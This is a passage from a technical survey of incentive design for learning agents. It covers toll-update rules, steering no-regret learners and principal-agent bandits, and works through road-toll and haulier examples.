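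Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated refitting converges to a single stable point if the ratio εβ/γ is below 1. ε measures how far the data move when the model changes, β measures how much the data affect the slope of the loss, and γ measures how strongly the loss curves as the model changes. In the revenue example, the ratio is 1/2, and the toll's distance from 1.67 halves at each revision. Small steps along the direct term alone also lead to a stable point if the response is weak enough.

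They also prove that stable and optimal points lie close together when the response is weak and the loss isn't too sensitive to the data. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which refitting nevertheless converges reliably to the worst possible model. In one version, the loss is θ^2/2 - θz and the outcome z always equals 0.6θ. Refitting multiplies θ by 0.6 each time, so it converges to zero. But the loss the forecaster actually experiences is 0.5θ^2 - 0.6θ^2 = -0.1θ^2, which is highest at zero.

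A survey, *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), describes a regularized version of refitting that prevents large jumps from one model to the next. This helps refitting reach stability, but that isn't what the road authority needs. Miller and colleagues instead recommend estimating how the data respond to the model, then optimizing as if the estimate were correct, which is the certainty equivalence approach of the previous two sections. The methods below take some account of how agents respond without estimating their costs from past behaviour.

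### One step each

The hypergradient formula applies at equilibrium, so after every change in the tolls, even a planner that knows M would have to wait for the agents to settle, or compute where they will settle, before changing the tolls again.

*Inducing Equilibria via Incentives* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2021) avoids this double loop with a method called simultaneous design-and-play. In each round, the agents take one step towards lower cost, and the planner takes one step along the hypergradient formula, using the agents' current actions in place of the equilibrium. The planner's direction is wrong at first, but if the process converges, the agents are at equilibrium and the formula is exact. The planner therefore can't settle at a merely stable point, as it can when it drops the second term.

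Their convergence proof assumes that the game has a single, strongly stable equilibrium under every incentive, and that the planner's objective is strongly convex in the incentive once the agents' response is included. They say the method can still find a local minimum without convexity. The agents may receive noisy information about their own costs, as drivers do when the weather changes, provided the errors average to zero.

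The planner's steps must shrink faster than the agents'. When actions are unrestricted, Liu and colleagues use planner steps proportional to 1/k in round k and agent steps proportional to 1/k^(2/3). The squared errors in both the incentive and the actions then fall at least as fast as k^(-2/3), so halving the distance from the best incentive takes at most about eight times as many rounds. When agents divide themselves among a fixed set of options, such as routes, the guaranteed rate is only k^(-2/7), and halving the distance can take 128 times as many rounds.

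The second version also needs a correction, because the process can break down if the share of drivers on some route gets too close to zero early on. The algorithm therefore mixes a small, shrinking amount of uniform choice into the drivers' behaviour. A simulation can include this step, but a road authority can't impose it on real drivers.

Liu and colleagues test their method mainly as a way to compute incentives. In one experiment, a regulator taxes the emissions of 100 firms that sell the same good. Design-and-play took 2.1 seconds, compared with 11.3 and 71.6 seconds for two double-loop methods. It needed more rounds (813, against 626 and 519), but each round took much less time.

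The other experiment set tolls on 20 roads in a standard model of the traffic network of Sioux Falls. The step sizes from the theory gave the fastest and steadiest convergence of the four settings tested. Without the mixing correction, the algorithm failed after a few rounds. The simulated drivers chose their routes partly at random. The authors propose this randomness for games with a connected set of equilibria, because it reduces the set to a single equilibrium.

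The planner still needs M, so in each round it must know how every agent's marginal cost changes with every action, at the current actions. With design-and-play, the planner doesn't have to wait for equilibrium, but a planner that doesn't initially know the agents' costs can't use it without some other source of information.

### Charging for the externality

Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Social Optimality in Games via Adaptive Incentive Design*, proposed a rule that doesn't use R at all. Let Φ(x) be the social cost that the planner wants to minimize. Agent i's externality is the difference between the marginal social cost of its action and its own marginal nominal cost:

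e_i(x) = ∂Φ/∂x_i - ∂l_i/∂x_i.

In each round, the planner moves every toll part of the way towards the current externality:

new p_i = (1 - b) p_i + b e_i(x).

The number b is between 0 and 1. If tolls and actions both stop changing, then p_i = e_i(x), and agent i's total marginal cost is ∂l_i/∂x_i + p_i = ∂Φ/∂x_i. The agents' equilibrium conditions are the same as the conditions for minimizing Φ. If Φ is strictly convex, only one point satisfies them, so the process can come to rest only at the social optimum. The tolls there are also unique, because they must equal the externality.

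The rule suits some objectives very well. Suppose the authority wants to minimize the sum of the two firms' nominal costs, (x_1 + x_2)^2 - 4x_1 - 5x_2. Firm 1's marginal social cost is 2x_1 + 2x_2 - 4 and its own marginal cost is 2x_1 + x_2 - 4, so its externality is simply x_2. Firm 2's is x_1. The values of c have cancelled, and the authority only has to count lorries. With b = 1 the process runs as follows:

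| Tolls (firm 1, firm 2) | Trips | Externalities |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 2) | (2, 1) |
| (2, 1) | (0, 2) | (2, 0) |
| (2, 0) | (0, 2.5) | (2.5, 0) |
| (2.5, 0) | (0, 2.5) | (2.5, 0) |

It stops at (0, 2.5), the division of the road with the lowest social cost. The theorem doesn't quite cover this example, because the social cost isn't strictly convex, but the rule works anyway. The authority did need to know how much congestion each lorry causes the other firm.

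The same cancellation occurs whenever the social cost is the sum of a known public cost and private costs that each depend only on the agent's own action. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents* (Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of electricity use, where the externality is the marginal public cost of one more unit. In general, though, the planner needs some way to learn each agent's marginal cost at its current action.

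### Why slow changes help

Agents rarely reach equilibrium immediately, so the planner has to revise the tolls while they are still adjusting. Maheshwari and colleagues handle this with a two-timescale argument. In round k, the agents move a fraction a_k of the way towards their next intended action, and the planner uses a fraction b_k in its rule for revising the tolls. Both fractions shrink, but b_k shrinks faster, so that b_k/a_k goes to zero. For example, a_k could be 1/k^0.6 and b_k could be 1/k.

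The proof then treats the two movements separately. Over any stretch in which the agents adjust substantially, the tolls hardly change, so the agents behave as if the tolls were fixed and approach x(p). Over the much longer stretches in which the tolls change, the agents are always close to equilibrium. The tolls therefore approximately follow the differential equation

dp/dt = e(x(p)) - p.

If this equation leads to the optimal tolls and nothing in the process grows without bound, the whole process leads to them too. The planner doesn't need to know whether the agents adjust by best responses, gradient steps or some other rule, as long as that rule would bring them to equilibrium under any fixed toll. The next section deals with agents who might not reach equilibrium under a fixed toll.

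The differential equation must still converge, and whether it does depends on the game. For aggregative games, in which an agent's cost depends on its own action and a weighted sum of the others' actions, Maheshwari and colleagues prove convergence from any starting point when costs are quadratic, actions are unbounded, and M is symmetric and positive definite. Symmetry means that any two agents affect each other's marginal costs equally. The planner's objective in the main theorem is half the squared distance from a target.

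Traffic on a network is harder. Each driver is a negligible part of the total and picks the route with the lowest travel time plus toll. If a road carries flow w and takes time t(w) to drive, one more driver delays everyone already on it by w t'(w) in total. The authority moves each road's toll towards this number, which it can calculate from traffic counts and the road's known congestion curve, without knowing drivers' destinations. Maheshwari and colleagues prove that the tolls converge to the ones that minimize total travel time if they start close enough to them. The proof also requires that, at the optimum, every route with the lowest travel time plus toll carries some traffic.

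### Two roads where the gradient vanishes

Maheshwari and colleagues object to gradient methods because the convergence proofs assume that the planner's objective is convex in the tolls, and it often isn't. Their counterexample has two parallel roads and one unit of traffic, and the travel time on each road equals its flow. When the tolls are equal, drivers split evenly and total travel time is 1/2. When the tolls differ by more than 1, everyone takes the road with the lower toll and total travel time is 1.

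Suppose the tolls start at (2, 0). All the traffic then takes road 2, and a small change in either toll doesn't change any driver's route. The gradient is therefore zero, and a planner that follows it never changes the tolls. Nearly all the tolls where the gradient is zero are bad ones like these.

The externality on each road is its flow, which is (0, 1) at the start. With b = 1/2, the tolls become (1, 0.5), traffic splits into (0.25, 0.75), and the next tolls are (0.625, 0.625). Traffic then splits evenly, and the tolls approach (1/2, 1/2).

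The example is a fair objection to the convexity assumption, but it is weaker evidence that the problem is common. Traffic already splits perfectly between the two roads when there are no tolls, so a planner would have to start with extremely unequal tolls to get stuck. And if drivers choose partly at random, as they do in Liu and colleagues' traffic model, some of them always react to a change in tolls. The gradient in the bad region is then small instead of zero, so progress would be slow but possible.

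### Following the gradient of social cost

For the authority's usual objective, 100 trips from each firm, the externality rule is less convenient. Nothing cancels, and the authority would have to know the firms' marginal costs. Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Incentive Design without Hypergradients*, remove this requirement with an even simpler rule:

new p = p + s ∇Φ(x).

Here s is the step size and ∇Φ(x) is the gradient of social cost with respect to the actions, evaluated at the observed response. The planner raises the toll on an action if society would be better off with less of it, and lowers the toll if society would be better off with more.

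This isn't the direction in which social cost falls fastest, because it ignores how a toll on one agent affects the others. But social cost still falls. When p moves in the direction w = ∇Φ, social cost changes at the rate w^T R w. Since R = -M^(-1), let v = M^(-1) w, so that w = Mv. The rate is then

w^T R w = -w^T v = -v^T M v.

If the symmetric part of M is positive definite, this is negative unless v is zero, which happens only when ∇Φ is zero. So the planner doesn't need to know M, only that it has this property, which is diagonal strict convexity with equal weights for all agents. If the condition held only with different weights, the planner would have to know them and put them into the rule.

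Without this property, the rule can push traffic the wrong way. This would happen in the earlier example with three times as much congestion, where, at an equilibrium with both firms on the road, a higher toll on firm 2 goes with more trips by firm 2.

For the two firms, let Φ be half the squared distance from (1, 1), so that ∇Φ is just the excess of each firm's trips over 100. With s = 1 and firms that settle completely between changes, the authority sees:

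| Tolls (firm 1, firm 2) | Trips | Excess over target |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 2) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (4/3, 4/3) | (1/3, 1/3) |
| (1/3, 4/3) | (11/9, 11/9) | (2/9, 2/9) |
| (5/9, 14/9) | (31/27, 31/27) | (4/27, 4/27) |

The tolls approach (1, 2), the right slopes, and after the first step the remaining error shrinks by a third with each step. The authority first raises firm 2's toll and leaves firm 1's unchanged. If it followed the hypergradient at the same point, it would also give firm 1 a small subsidy, since that would help keep firm 2 off the road.

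In this example, the social-gradient rule converges faster than hypergradient descent, even though the latter follows the steepest direction. With the best fixed step size for each method, the social-gradient rule halves the error every round, while hypergradient descent reduces it by only a fifth. The hypergradient contains M^(-1) twice (once in R and once in how far traffic is from the target), so it is especially small in the directions where the firms respond least.

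The rule looks different from the externality update, but at an exact equilibrium away from the edge they are the same. The externality update changes the tolls by b times

e(x) - p = ∇Φ(x) - (g(x) + p),

and the bracket is the list of the agents' total marginal costs, which is zero at equilibrium. What remains is b ∇Φ(x). Maheshwari and colleagues use this identity in one of their proofs. It also suggests that their condition that M be symmetric is stronger than necessary for aggregative games, because the argument with v above only uses the symmetric part.

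### When the agents haven't settled

The two rules update tolls differently away from equilibrium. Suppose the authority has just put a toll of 1 on firm 2 and neither firm has changed its traffic yet, so the authority still observes (1, 2). The firms' marginal nominal costs at that point are zero, so the externalities are (0, 1) and the externality rule leaves the tolls unchanged. The social-gradient rule raises firm 2's toll to 2 because the firm is still 100 trips over its target.

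The firms' trips may never settle if the authority changes the tolls while the firms are still adjusting. Suppose each firm reduces its trips every day by a quarter of its total marginal cost, and the authority applies the social-gradient rule daily with s = 1. At the start, firm 2 makes 100 more trips than firm 1. After four days it makes 20 fewer, and after seven days 102 fewer, because the authority kept raising firm 2's toll while the firm was still reacting to earlier increases. The difference then swings back and continues to oscillate without dying out.

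The distance from the target eventually shrinks by about 9% a day with s = 0.3, but by only 3.5% with s = 0.1, because the authority is too cautious. The externality rule converges even with b = 1 and shrinks the distance by about 16% a day, but it requires the authority to observe the firms' marginal costs every day.

Vasileiou and colleagues rely on the same shrinking steps as Maheshwari and colleagues to rule out such swings, and their simulations show the same trade-off. They again used the two coupled oscillators, with pulls towards zero strong enough to guarantee a single equilibrium, and players who followed their own gradients. When the planner's steps shrank only slightly faster than the players', the incentives were noticeably off course for a while. When they shrank much faster, the incentives were still far from their final values at the end of the run. In a second game, with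 five players on a network, the method converged from all 100 random starting points, both when the players jumped to equilibrium and when they used best responses.

The convergence proof also requires the planner to know a safe set of incentives and reject any update that would leave it, which is awkward for a method meant for planners who don't know the agents' costs. For every incentive in this set, the agents' equilibrium must be away from the edge, and the social cost must stay below some level that is lower than the lowest social cost anywhere on the edge. Without such a set, the planner might push the agents into a region where the argument with R no longer holds.

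But the planner can't tell which incentives are safe without knowing how the agents respond to them. Vasileiou and colleagues call this a necessary compromise and suggest that a conservative estimate would partly meet the need. In the road example, the lowest social cost on the edge is 1/2, when one firm makes 100 trips and the other none. The toll-free traffic (1, 2) also has a social cost of 1/2, so the run in the table began just outside the region that the theorem covers. It still converged, and the true range of safe starting points is probably much wider than the guaranteed one.

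### A follower who plans ahead

So far each agent has chosen a single number per round. Many agents make a sequence of decisions, each of which affects the situation they face next. The standard model is a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between states, and its action in each state determines its reward and the probabilities of the next state. The planner can add a payment for taking a particular action in a particular state.

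Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Model Design for Markov Decision Process*, studied a designer who can change the rewards or the transition probabilities. In their gradient method, the designer predicts the agent's reaction from a model of its decision process. The designer in Ma et al.'s method observes the reaction instead, and needs to know the transition probabilities but not the agent's rewards.

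The method relies on the assumption that the follower chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is the total discounted reward the follower expects after an action. The follower therefore picks better actions more often, but not always. The temperature τ measures how random its choices are, and the leader knows the value of τ.

In the simplest case the follower makes one choice between two outcomes. The leader gains 1 from the first outcome, and the follower prefers the second. If the leader pays y for the first outcome and the follower chooses it with probability q, then

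dq/dy = q(1 - q)/τ.

The leader can observe q and knows τ, so it can calculate the effect of a higher payment without learning the follower's rewards. If τ is 0.1 and the follower picks the first outcome 20% of the time, q rises at a rate of 1.6 per unit of payment. Ma et al. count the cost of the payment as y, which rises by only 1 per unit, so the leader should raise the payment.

With longer sequences, a payment also changes the value of earlier actions that lead to it. Ma et al. show that the derivative of Q with respect to a payment is the expected number of times the follower will go on to collect it, with later occasions discounted. The leader can estimate this number by counting. The leader then multiplies it by an estimate of how its own reward depends on the follower's choices, using separate observations for the two estimates so that their errors aren't correlated.

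Ma et al. state that the resulting gradient estimate is unbiased. This can't be exactly true for small samples, because the leader also estimates the follower's choice probabilities by counting. If the leader sees each state only once, it estimates that every action the follower took had probability one, and the estimated gradient is zero. The bias should disappear as the sample grows.

The guarantee is convergence to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, but that point may not be the best set of payments. In the one-choice example, suppose the follower's preference for the second outcome is worth 1 and τ is 0.1. Paying nothing is best for the leader. But if the leader starts with a payment above about 0.8, following the gradient takes it to a payment of 1.21. The follower then chooses the leader's outcome 89% of the time, and the leader is about 0.32 worse off than if it had paid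 nothing.

In the first experiment, a follower moved through a small network and earned a reward at one end point, while the leader wanted it to reach another. Without payments, the leader's expected reward was 0.15. When payments were cheap, the leader offered 1.33 for reaching its preferred end point, and its expected reward rose to 0.65. When they were expensive, it offered nothing. Without knowing the follower's rewards, the leader found nearly the same payments after 200 updates. This held even with only 20 observed runs per update, although the results fluctuated. Those updates still required 4,000 runs in total, and the follower's preferences stayed the same throughout.

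The method also assumes that τ is known, and the paper leaves open how well it works when the assumed value is slightly wrong. If the leader thinks τ is 0.1 but it is 0.2, the leader will overestimate the effect of every payment by a factor of two.

*Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (Wei, Han and Fu, 2026) extends this line of work to several followers who don't affect one another but whose combined behaviour matters to the leader. The followers need not choose at random, so several plans may be equally good for a follower under the same payments. The leader chooses among these plans, which assumes that followers break ties in the leader's favour. The method once again requires a known model of each follower, including its rewards, so it doesn't handle unknown preferences.

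### What the planner has to know

| Method | What the planner uses | Main assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated refitting | outcomes under the current rule | weak response compared with the curvature of the loss | a stable point, possibly a bad one |
| Design-and-play | actions and the matrix M at those actions | one strongly stable equilibrium; objective strongly convex in the incentive | the optimum, at a known rate |
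| Externality update | actions and the gap between marginal social and private cost | agents settle under fixed incentives; slow changes | the optimum, from anywhere in some aggregative games and from nearby in routing games |
| Social gradient | actions and the gradient of social cost | M has a positive definite symmetric part; slow changes; a known safe set | the optimum, from anywhere in the safe set |
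| Ma et al. | observed sequences of states and actions | random choice with known temperature; known transitions | a stationary point |
| Wei and colleagues | a full model of every follower | independent followers; ties broken in the leader's favour | a stationary point |

Whether the social-gradient rule needs the least information depends on the authority's objective. If the authority wants 100 trips from each firm, it knows ∇Φ but not the firms' marginal costs, so it can use only the social-gradient rule. If it wants to minimize the firms' total costs, ∇Φ contains the unknown c, and only the externality is easy to calculate.

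Both rules also assume that social cost depends only on actions, not on payments. For a fixed target this is a mild restriction, because the authority can use the fixed part of each toll to cancel the payment at the target. But if payments are costly, the best target depends on how much the authority must pay to reach it. The revenue-seeking authority at the start of this section and Ma et al.'s leader both have this problem, so they need to know how strongly agents respond, not just in which direction. Maheshwari and colleagues leave social costs that include the incentives to future work.

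Planners who skip estimation also have to start again when their aims change. In the earlier example of the strengthened bridge, moving the target from (1, 1) to (2, 1) meant changing the tolls from (1, 2) to (-1, 1). With s = 1 and firms that settle each time, the social-gradient rule takes seven rounds to bring both tolls within 0.1 of their new values. An authority that had estimated all the firms' coefficients could set the new tolls on the first day. But the social-gradient rule needs no random tolls, because it uses the remaining error in the traffic to correct the next toll. Seven rounds of adjustment are probably less trouble than a programme of experiments if the target changes every few years, but the authority would never catch up if the target changed with the weather.

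## Incentives for agents who learn by trial and error

The methods described so far need agents who play an equilibrium, or who would reach one if the planner kept its incentives fixed. Real firms may do neither. For example, a haulier that tries different routes and favours those that have been profitable may keep switching routes for as long as the other firms do.

A weaker assumption is that each agent has no regret. Suppose an agent picks one of m actions in each round, and let u_t(a) be what action a would have earned it in round t, given what everyone else did. Agents here maximize payoffs instead of minimizing costs, and payments go from the planner to the agents. If the agent actually chose a_t, its regret after T rounds is

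R = max over a of Σ (u_t(a) - u_t(a_t)).

The agent's regret, R, which is separate from the planner's, is the extra payoff the agent would have received over T rounds by always playing the single action that was best in hindsight. A no-regret agent's average regret, R/T, goes to zero as T grows, whatever the planner and the other agents do.

An agent can keep its regret low with a simple procedure such as multiplicative weights, which picks each action with a probability that rises exponentially with the total the action would have earned so far. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the agent's regret is at most √(T log m). With two actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 83, or less than 0.01 per round. The agent doesn't need to know its own payoffs in advance.

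Having no regret is a much weaker condition than playing an equilibrium. Suppose two haulage firms swap cargo every day at one of two depots, old or new. Each earns 1 if they go to the same depot and 0 if they miss each other. Over ten days, they meet at the old depot on four days and at the new one on four. They miss each other on the other two days, with each firm going to the old depot once. Each firm earns 8. If either had gone to one depot every day, it would have met the other on only five days, so neither has any regret.

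They could repeat this pattern forever, missing each other one day in five. *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (2025) notes that no-regret play converges only in its long-run frequencies, and only to the set of coarse correlated equilibria. In such an equilibrium, the agents' actions may be related in any way, as long as no agent would do better by committing to one action in advance.

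An agent can ignore the incentives for a while without violating the assumption, so the planner can't rely on how agents behave in any particular round and can control only averages over many rounds.

### Moving both firms to the new depot

Suppose the road to the old depot passes a school, so the planner wants both firms to use the new depot. Both firms using the new depot is already an equilibrium, but so is both using the old one. A firm that switched to the new depot alone would lose 1 a day, so a plain subsidy would have to exceed 1 a day, and the planner might have to pay it to both firms indefinitely.

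Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, found a much cheaper rule for a planner that knows the payoffs. It pays an agent only for taking its target action. The payment is a small bonus α if everyone else also takes theirs, and 1 + α if anyone doesn't. For each firm this gives:

| The other firm goes to | Payoff at the old depot | Payoff at the new depot before payment | Payment at the new depot | Total at the new depot |
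|---|---|---|---|---|
| the old depot | 1 | 0 | 1 + α | 1 + α |
| the new depot | 0 | 1 | α | 1 + α |

The larger payment compensates a firm that moves alone. Once both firms have moved, the planner still promises this compensation but no longer has to pay it, and each firm receives only α.

The bonus is necessary because, with compensation alone, a firm does equally well at either depot when the other firm is at the old one. Both firms could then stay at the old depot forever with no regret, which would defeat the planner's purpose. The bonus makes the new depot strictly better whatever the other firm does.

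Every day at the old depot now costs a firm at least α compared with always going to the new one. A firm whose regret is at most R can therefore go there on at most R/α days. Its average payment is at most α + R/(αT), where the first term is the bonus and the second is the compensation for days when the other firm is at the old depot. If the firms' regret over 10,000 days is at most 100 each, the guarantees are:

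| Bonus α | Days each firm may spend at the old depot | Average daily payment to each firm, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 1.01 |
| 0.05 | 2,000 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 500 | 0.25 |

A bonus of 0.1 gives the lowest bound on payments, and both firms are then at the new depot on at least 8,000 days. To choose this bonus, the planner has to know how much regret the firms may have and how long the scheme will last.

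Zhang and colleagues set α = √ε for n agents, where ε is proportional to n times the agents' average regret. They prove that the average payment and the distance from the target are both at most 2√ε. This distance is the sum, over all outcomes, of the difference between how often the outcome occurs and how often it should. If regret grows as √T over T rounds, both bounds fall as T^(-1/4), so halving them takes 16 times as many rounds.

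### Why a fixed total budget isn't enough

The average daily payment goes to zero as the number of days grows, but the total keeps growing. Over a million days with regret of at most 1,000, the best bonus in the example is about 0.032 and the average daily payment to each firm is at most 0.063. Each firm's total can reach 63,000, compared with 2,000 over 10,000 days.

Zhang and colleagues use a coordination game like this one to prove that no fixed total budget is enough. Suppose the planner can spend 50 in all, and both firms go to the old depot except on days when the planner offers one of them more than 1, enough to make moving alone worthwhile. That firm then moves while the other stays behind, and the planner has to pay. This can happen fewer than 50 times before the money runs out. The firms' total regret from those days is therefore limited, and their average regret goes to zero even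 though they spend nearly all their time at the old depot.

These firms behave as if they wanted to use up the budget. The no-regret assumption allows this, but many real learners would be easier to steer. Firms that used multiplicative weights would tend to stay at the new depot after the payments stopped, because each day there would add to its lead over the old one. The proof therefore shows that no fixed budget is guaranteed to work for every no-regret agent, but one could still work for a known type of learner.

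The firms' past experience can also slow the planner down. If the firms use multiplicative weights and have already met at the old depot for 100 days, the new depot's cumulative payoff is 100 behind. A bonus of 0.1 closes that gap by 0.1 a day, so closing it takes about 1,000 days. A bonus of 1 would take about 100 days, so it may be worth paying more at first and less later.

### Games with several moves

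In an extensive-form game, agents move one after another, possibly without seeing everything that happened earlier. A strategy specifies what an agent would do in every situation it might face. If the planner sees these full strategies, Zhang and colleagues obtain the same T^(-1/4) rate with a similar rule. The planner pays each agent a small bonus for following its target strategy and adjusts the agent's payoff to what it would have been if all the other agents had followed theirs.

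The planner usually sees only the moves that agents actually make, and in that case no fixed limit on the payment per round is enough for every game. In the counterexample, n agents each choose between a safe action and a cooperative one that succeeds only if everyone cooperates. In most rounds, a random draw selects only one agent to move. If the planner rewarded cooperation in those rounds, it would have to keep paying after everyone had started to cooperate. To reward only an agent who cooperates while others don't, it has to wait for a round in which the draw selects everyone, that agent moves first and the next one plays safe. Such rounds are so rare that the reward would have to be more than n/2, even though no payoff in the game is above 1.

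If the largest payment can grow slowly with the length of the game T, as T^(1/8), steering is possible again. But the guaranteed average payment falls only as T^(-1/8), so halving it takes 256 times as many rounds. Steering worked better in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, where a fixed payment limit of 8 or less was enough to bring a standard learning algorithm to the exact equilibrium in most of the test games.

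Some targets require the agents to randomize. Payments alone can't reliably make them do so, because an agent that is willing to randomize is indifferent between its actions and has no reason to choose them in the right proportions. Zhang and colleagues therefore let the planner also send each agent private advice. The target is then for each agent to follow its advice, a definite action that the planner can reward as before.

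So far the planner has known which equilibrium it wants. Finding the best one in a large game can take a long computation, so Zhang and colleagues also give a method that computes it while steering the agents. The planner uses its own no-regret algorithm to choose advice and pays the agents to follow that advice. The average payment, the distance from the target and the planner's shortfall from its best possible result all fall as T^(-1/6). Halving them takes 64 times as many rounds, compared with 16 when the planner knows the target. The method also works if the planner doesn't know all the ways an agent could deviate. The problem is still open for extensive-form games in which the planner sees only the actual moves.

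### One agent with hidden rewards

All of these methods require the planner to know the agents' payoffs. In the simplest case where the planner doesn't know them, a single agent knows its own rewards and always picks the action with the highest reward plus payment. The planner sees the agent's choice but not the agent's reward. The planner also gets its own random rewards, which it sees only for the actions the agent takes, and has to learn from them how much each action is worth to it. Learning the value of actions in this way is called a multi-armed bandit problem, after slot machines, so the combined problem is called a principal-agent bandit.

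With continuous actions, each response gave the planner an equation, but here it gives only inequalities, because the chosen action's reward plus payment must be at least as high as any other action's. In *Learning to Incentivize Perfect-Knowledge Agents with Unobserved Rewards*, Dogan, Shen and Aswani (2023) have the planner keep every set of rewards that satisfies all the inequalities so far. Occasionally the planner offers random payments to rule out more of these sets. Otherwise it picks the action that seems best for itself and offers the smallest payment that should get the agent to choose that action, plus a margin for error. They prove that the planner's regret, compared with a planner that knows all the average rewards, grows no faster than √(T log T).

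The random payments become inefficient when there are many actions. To compare two actions, the planner needs payments that make both more attractive than all the others, and random payments rarely do this. The regret bound therefore grows exponentially with the number of actions (Scheid, Tiapkin and colleagues, 2024, *Incentivized Learning in Principal-Agent Bandit Games*).

Scheid and colleagues use binary search instead. Suppose a haulier earns 0.7 from using the town road and 0.4 from the ring road, and the planner knows only that both numbers are between 0 and 1. The planner offers payments for using the ring road:

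| Offer | Firm's choice | What the planner learns about the smallest payment that works |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | ring road | between 0 and 0.5 |
| 0.25 | town road | between 0.25 and 0.5 |
| 0.375 | ring road | between 0.25 and 0.375 |
| 0.3125 | ring road | between 0.25 and 0.3125 |
| 0.28125 | town road | between 0.28125 and 0.3125 |

The firm changes its choice at a payment of 0.3, which is how much more the town road is worth to it. After log2 T offers, the planner knows this payment to within 1/T, so overpaying slightly in every later round costs it at most about 2 in total. With five actions and 10,000 rounds, the whole search takes only 70 rounds. The search assumes that the firm is myopic.

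The planner then uses an ordinary bandit algorithm to choose between actions, subtracting the payment for each action from its own reward. Suppose the planner gains 0.2 when the firm takes the town road and 0.6 when it takes the ring road. After paying the firm 0.3 to take the ring road, the planner keeps 0.3, which is more than the 0.2 it would get from the town road. Because the planner has to cover exactly what the firm gives up, its best action is always the one with the highest combined reward.

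With K actions, the planner's regret grows no faster than √(KT log T), or only logarithmically if the best action is better than the others by a fixed margin. The first bound is close to the best possible, since even an ordinary bandit algorithm that faced no agent would have regret of at least order √(KT). Scheid and colleagues also let the available actions change from round to round, and they obtain a bound of order d√T log T if rewards depend linearly on d known features of an action.

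In *Learning to Incentivize in Repeated Principal-Agent Problems with Adversarial Agent Arrivals* (2025), a different agent arrives each round, and the types of agent can come in any order. The planner already knows how each type responds to payments but doesn't see which type has arrived, so it has to learn which types it is facing.

### When the agent doesn't know its own rewards

Binary search is fragile because it never rechecks an answer. If the haulier refuses the offer of 0.5 by mistake, the planner tries only higher payments, settles near 0.5 and overpays by about 0.2 every time. If the haulier accepts 0.25 by mistake, the planner settles on about 0.25, which the haulier will refuse from then on. An agent that is still learning what its actions are worth will make mistakes like these.

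Dogan, Shen and Aswani (2023), in *When the Agent Learns Too*, assume that the agent's probability of making a mistake in round t is at most k√(log(2t)/t) for some constant k. With k = 1, this limit is about 23% at round 100 and 3% at round 10,000. The planner now picks the estimate with the smallest total violation of the inequalities, instead of discarding every estimate that violates one, and it experiments more often. But it can't learn reliably until the agent is mostly choosing correctly. Its regret bound over T rounds grows as about T^(11/12), only slightly slower than T, so halving the bound on average regret per round takes about 4,000 times as many rounds.

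*Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents* (Liu and Ratliff, 2024) improved this bound to order √T, ignoring logarithms. It also studied a more realistic agent, which judges each action by the average reward that action has given it so far. The payment the planner is searching for therefore changes as the agent learns. If the haulier has never tried the ring road and assumes it is worth nothing, the planner has to pay 0.7 for the first trip. Once the haulier has seen that the ring road is worth about 0.4, a payment of 0.3 is enough.

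One more trip can change the average a lot if the firm has rarely used that road, but hardly at all if the firm has used it often. Liu and Ratliff's algorithm gradually rules out actions that are bad for the planner, but still has the agent take them occasionally so that later searches work well. If the agent also tries actions at random, the algorithm repeats its searches several times and uses medians, so that a few odd choices don't distort the results.

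| How the agent chooses | Source | Planner's regret grows no faster than |
|---|---|---|
| knows its rewards | Scheid and colleagues | √(KT log T) |
| knows its rewards, with rarer and rarer mistakes | Dogan and colleagues | about T^(11/12) |
| knows its rewards, with rarer and rarer mistakes | Liu and Ratliff | √(KT) log² T |
| uses its average rewards so far | Liu and Ratliff | √(KT log T) |
| uses its average rewards so far and sometimes experiments | Liu and Ratliff | K^(1/3) T^(2/3) log^(2/3) T |

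So an agent's ignorance of its own rewards doesn't worsen the rate by itself, but it does when the agent also experiments at random. But when the agent acts on its averages, Liu and Ratliff compare their planner with one that knows those averages, not with one facing a well-informed agent. If the haulier wrongly thinks the ring road is worthless, the planner used for comparison also has to pay 0.7.

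The differences between these rates matter over realistic periods. Dogan and colleagues based a simulation on patients who take statins, with four levels of adherence and weekly payments for 2,100 weeks, or about 40 years. Ignoring constants and logarithms, √(KT) is then about 92, K^(1/3) T^(2/3) is about 260 and T^(11/12) is about 1,110. The last is more than half the number of weeks, so that bound guarantees little for a single patient, even over 40 years.

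Liu and Ratliff also describe another 2024 paper by Scheid and colleagues, which obtains a rate of about T^(3/4) for no-regret agents. That paper assumes that the agent has little regret over every stretch in which the payments stay constant, not just over the whole period. An agent that follows its averages may not satisfy this assumption, because it can stick with a poor action without trying a better one.

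### Learning the payoffs of a whole game

An ordinary no-regret agent is harder to learn about because it responds to the whole history of payments. If it has done much better so far than any single action would have, it can do almost anything for a long time before it has any regret. A planner that raised its offer and saw no change wouldn't know whether the offer was too low or the agent's past gains were allowing it to ignore a good offer.

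The method in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* works for any no-regret agent. The planner treats the interaction as a zero-sum game in which the agent tries to maximize its reward plus payment and the planner tries to minimize it. The planner starts by paying 1 for each of the m actions. After each round, it slightly lowers the payment for the action the agent took and raises the others, so that the total stays at m. It doesn't need to know the agent's rewards to do this.

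In the haulier example, the payments start at (1, 1), which makes the town road worth 1.7 to the firm and the ring road 1.4. The firm takes the town road, so the planner lowers that road's payment by 0.01 a day and raises the ring road's by the same amount. After 15 days the payments are (0.85, 1.15), and both roads are worth 1.55. A firm with a long memory may keep taking the town road for a while, so the payments overshoot and later swing back. The planner therefore uses the average payment over the whole period, which approaches (0.85, 1.15). The difference of 0.3 is again how much more the town road is worth to the firm without payments.

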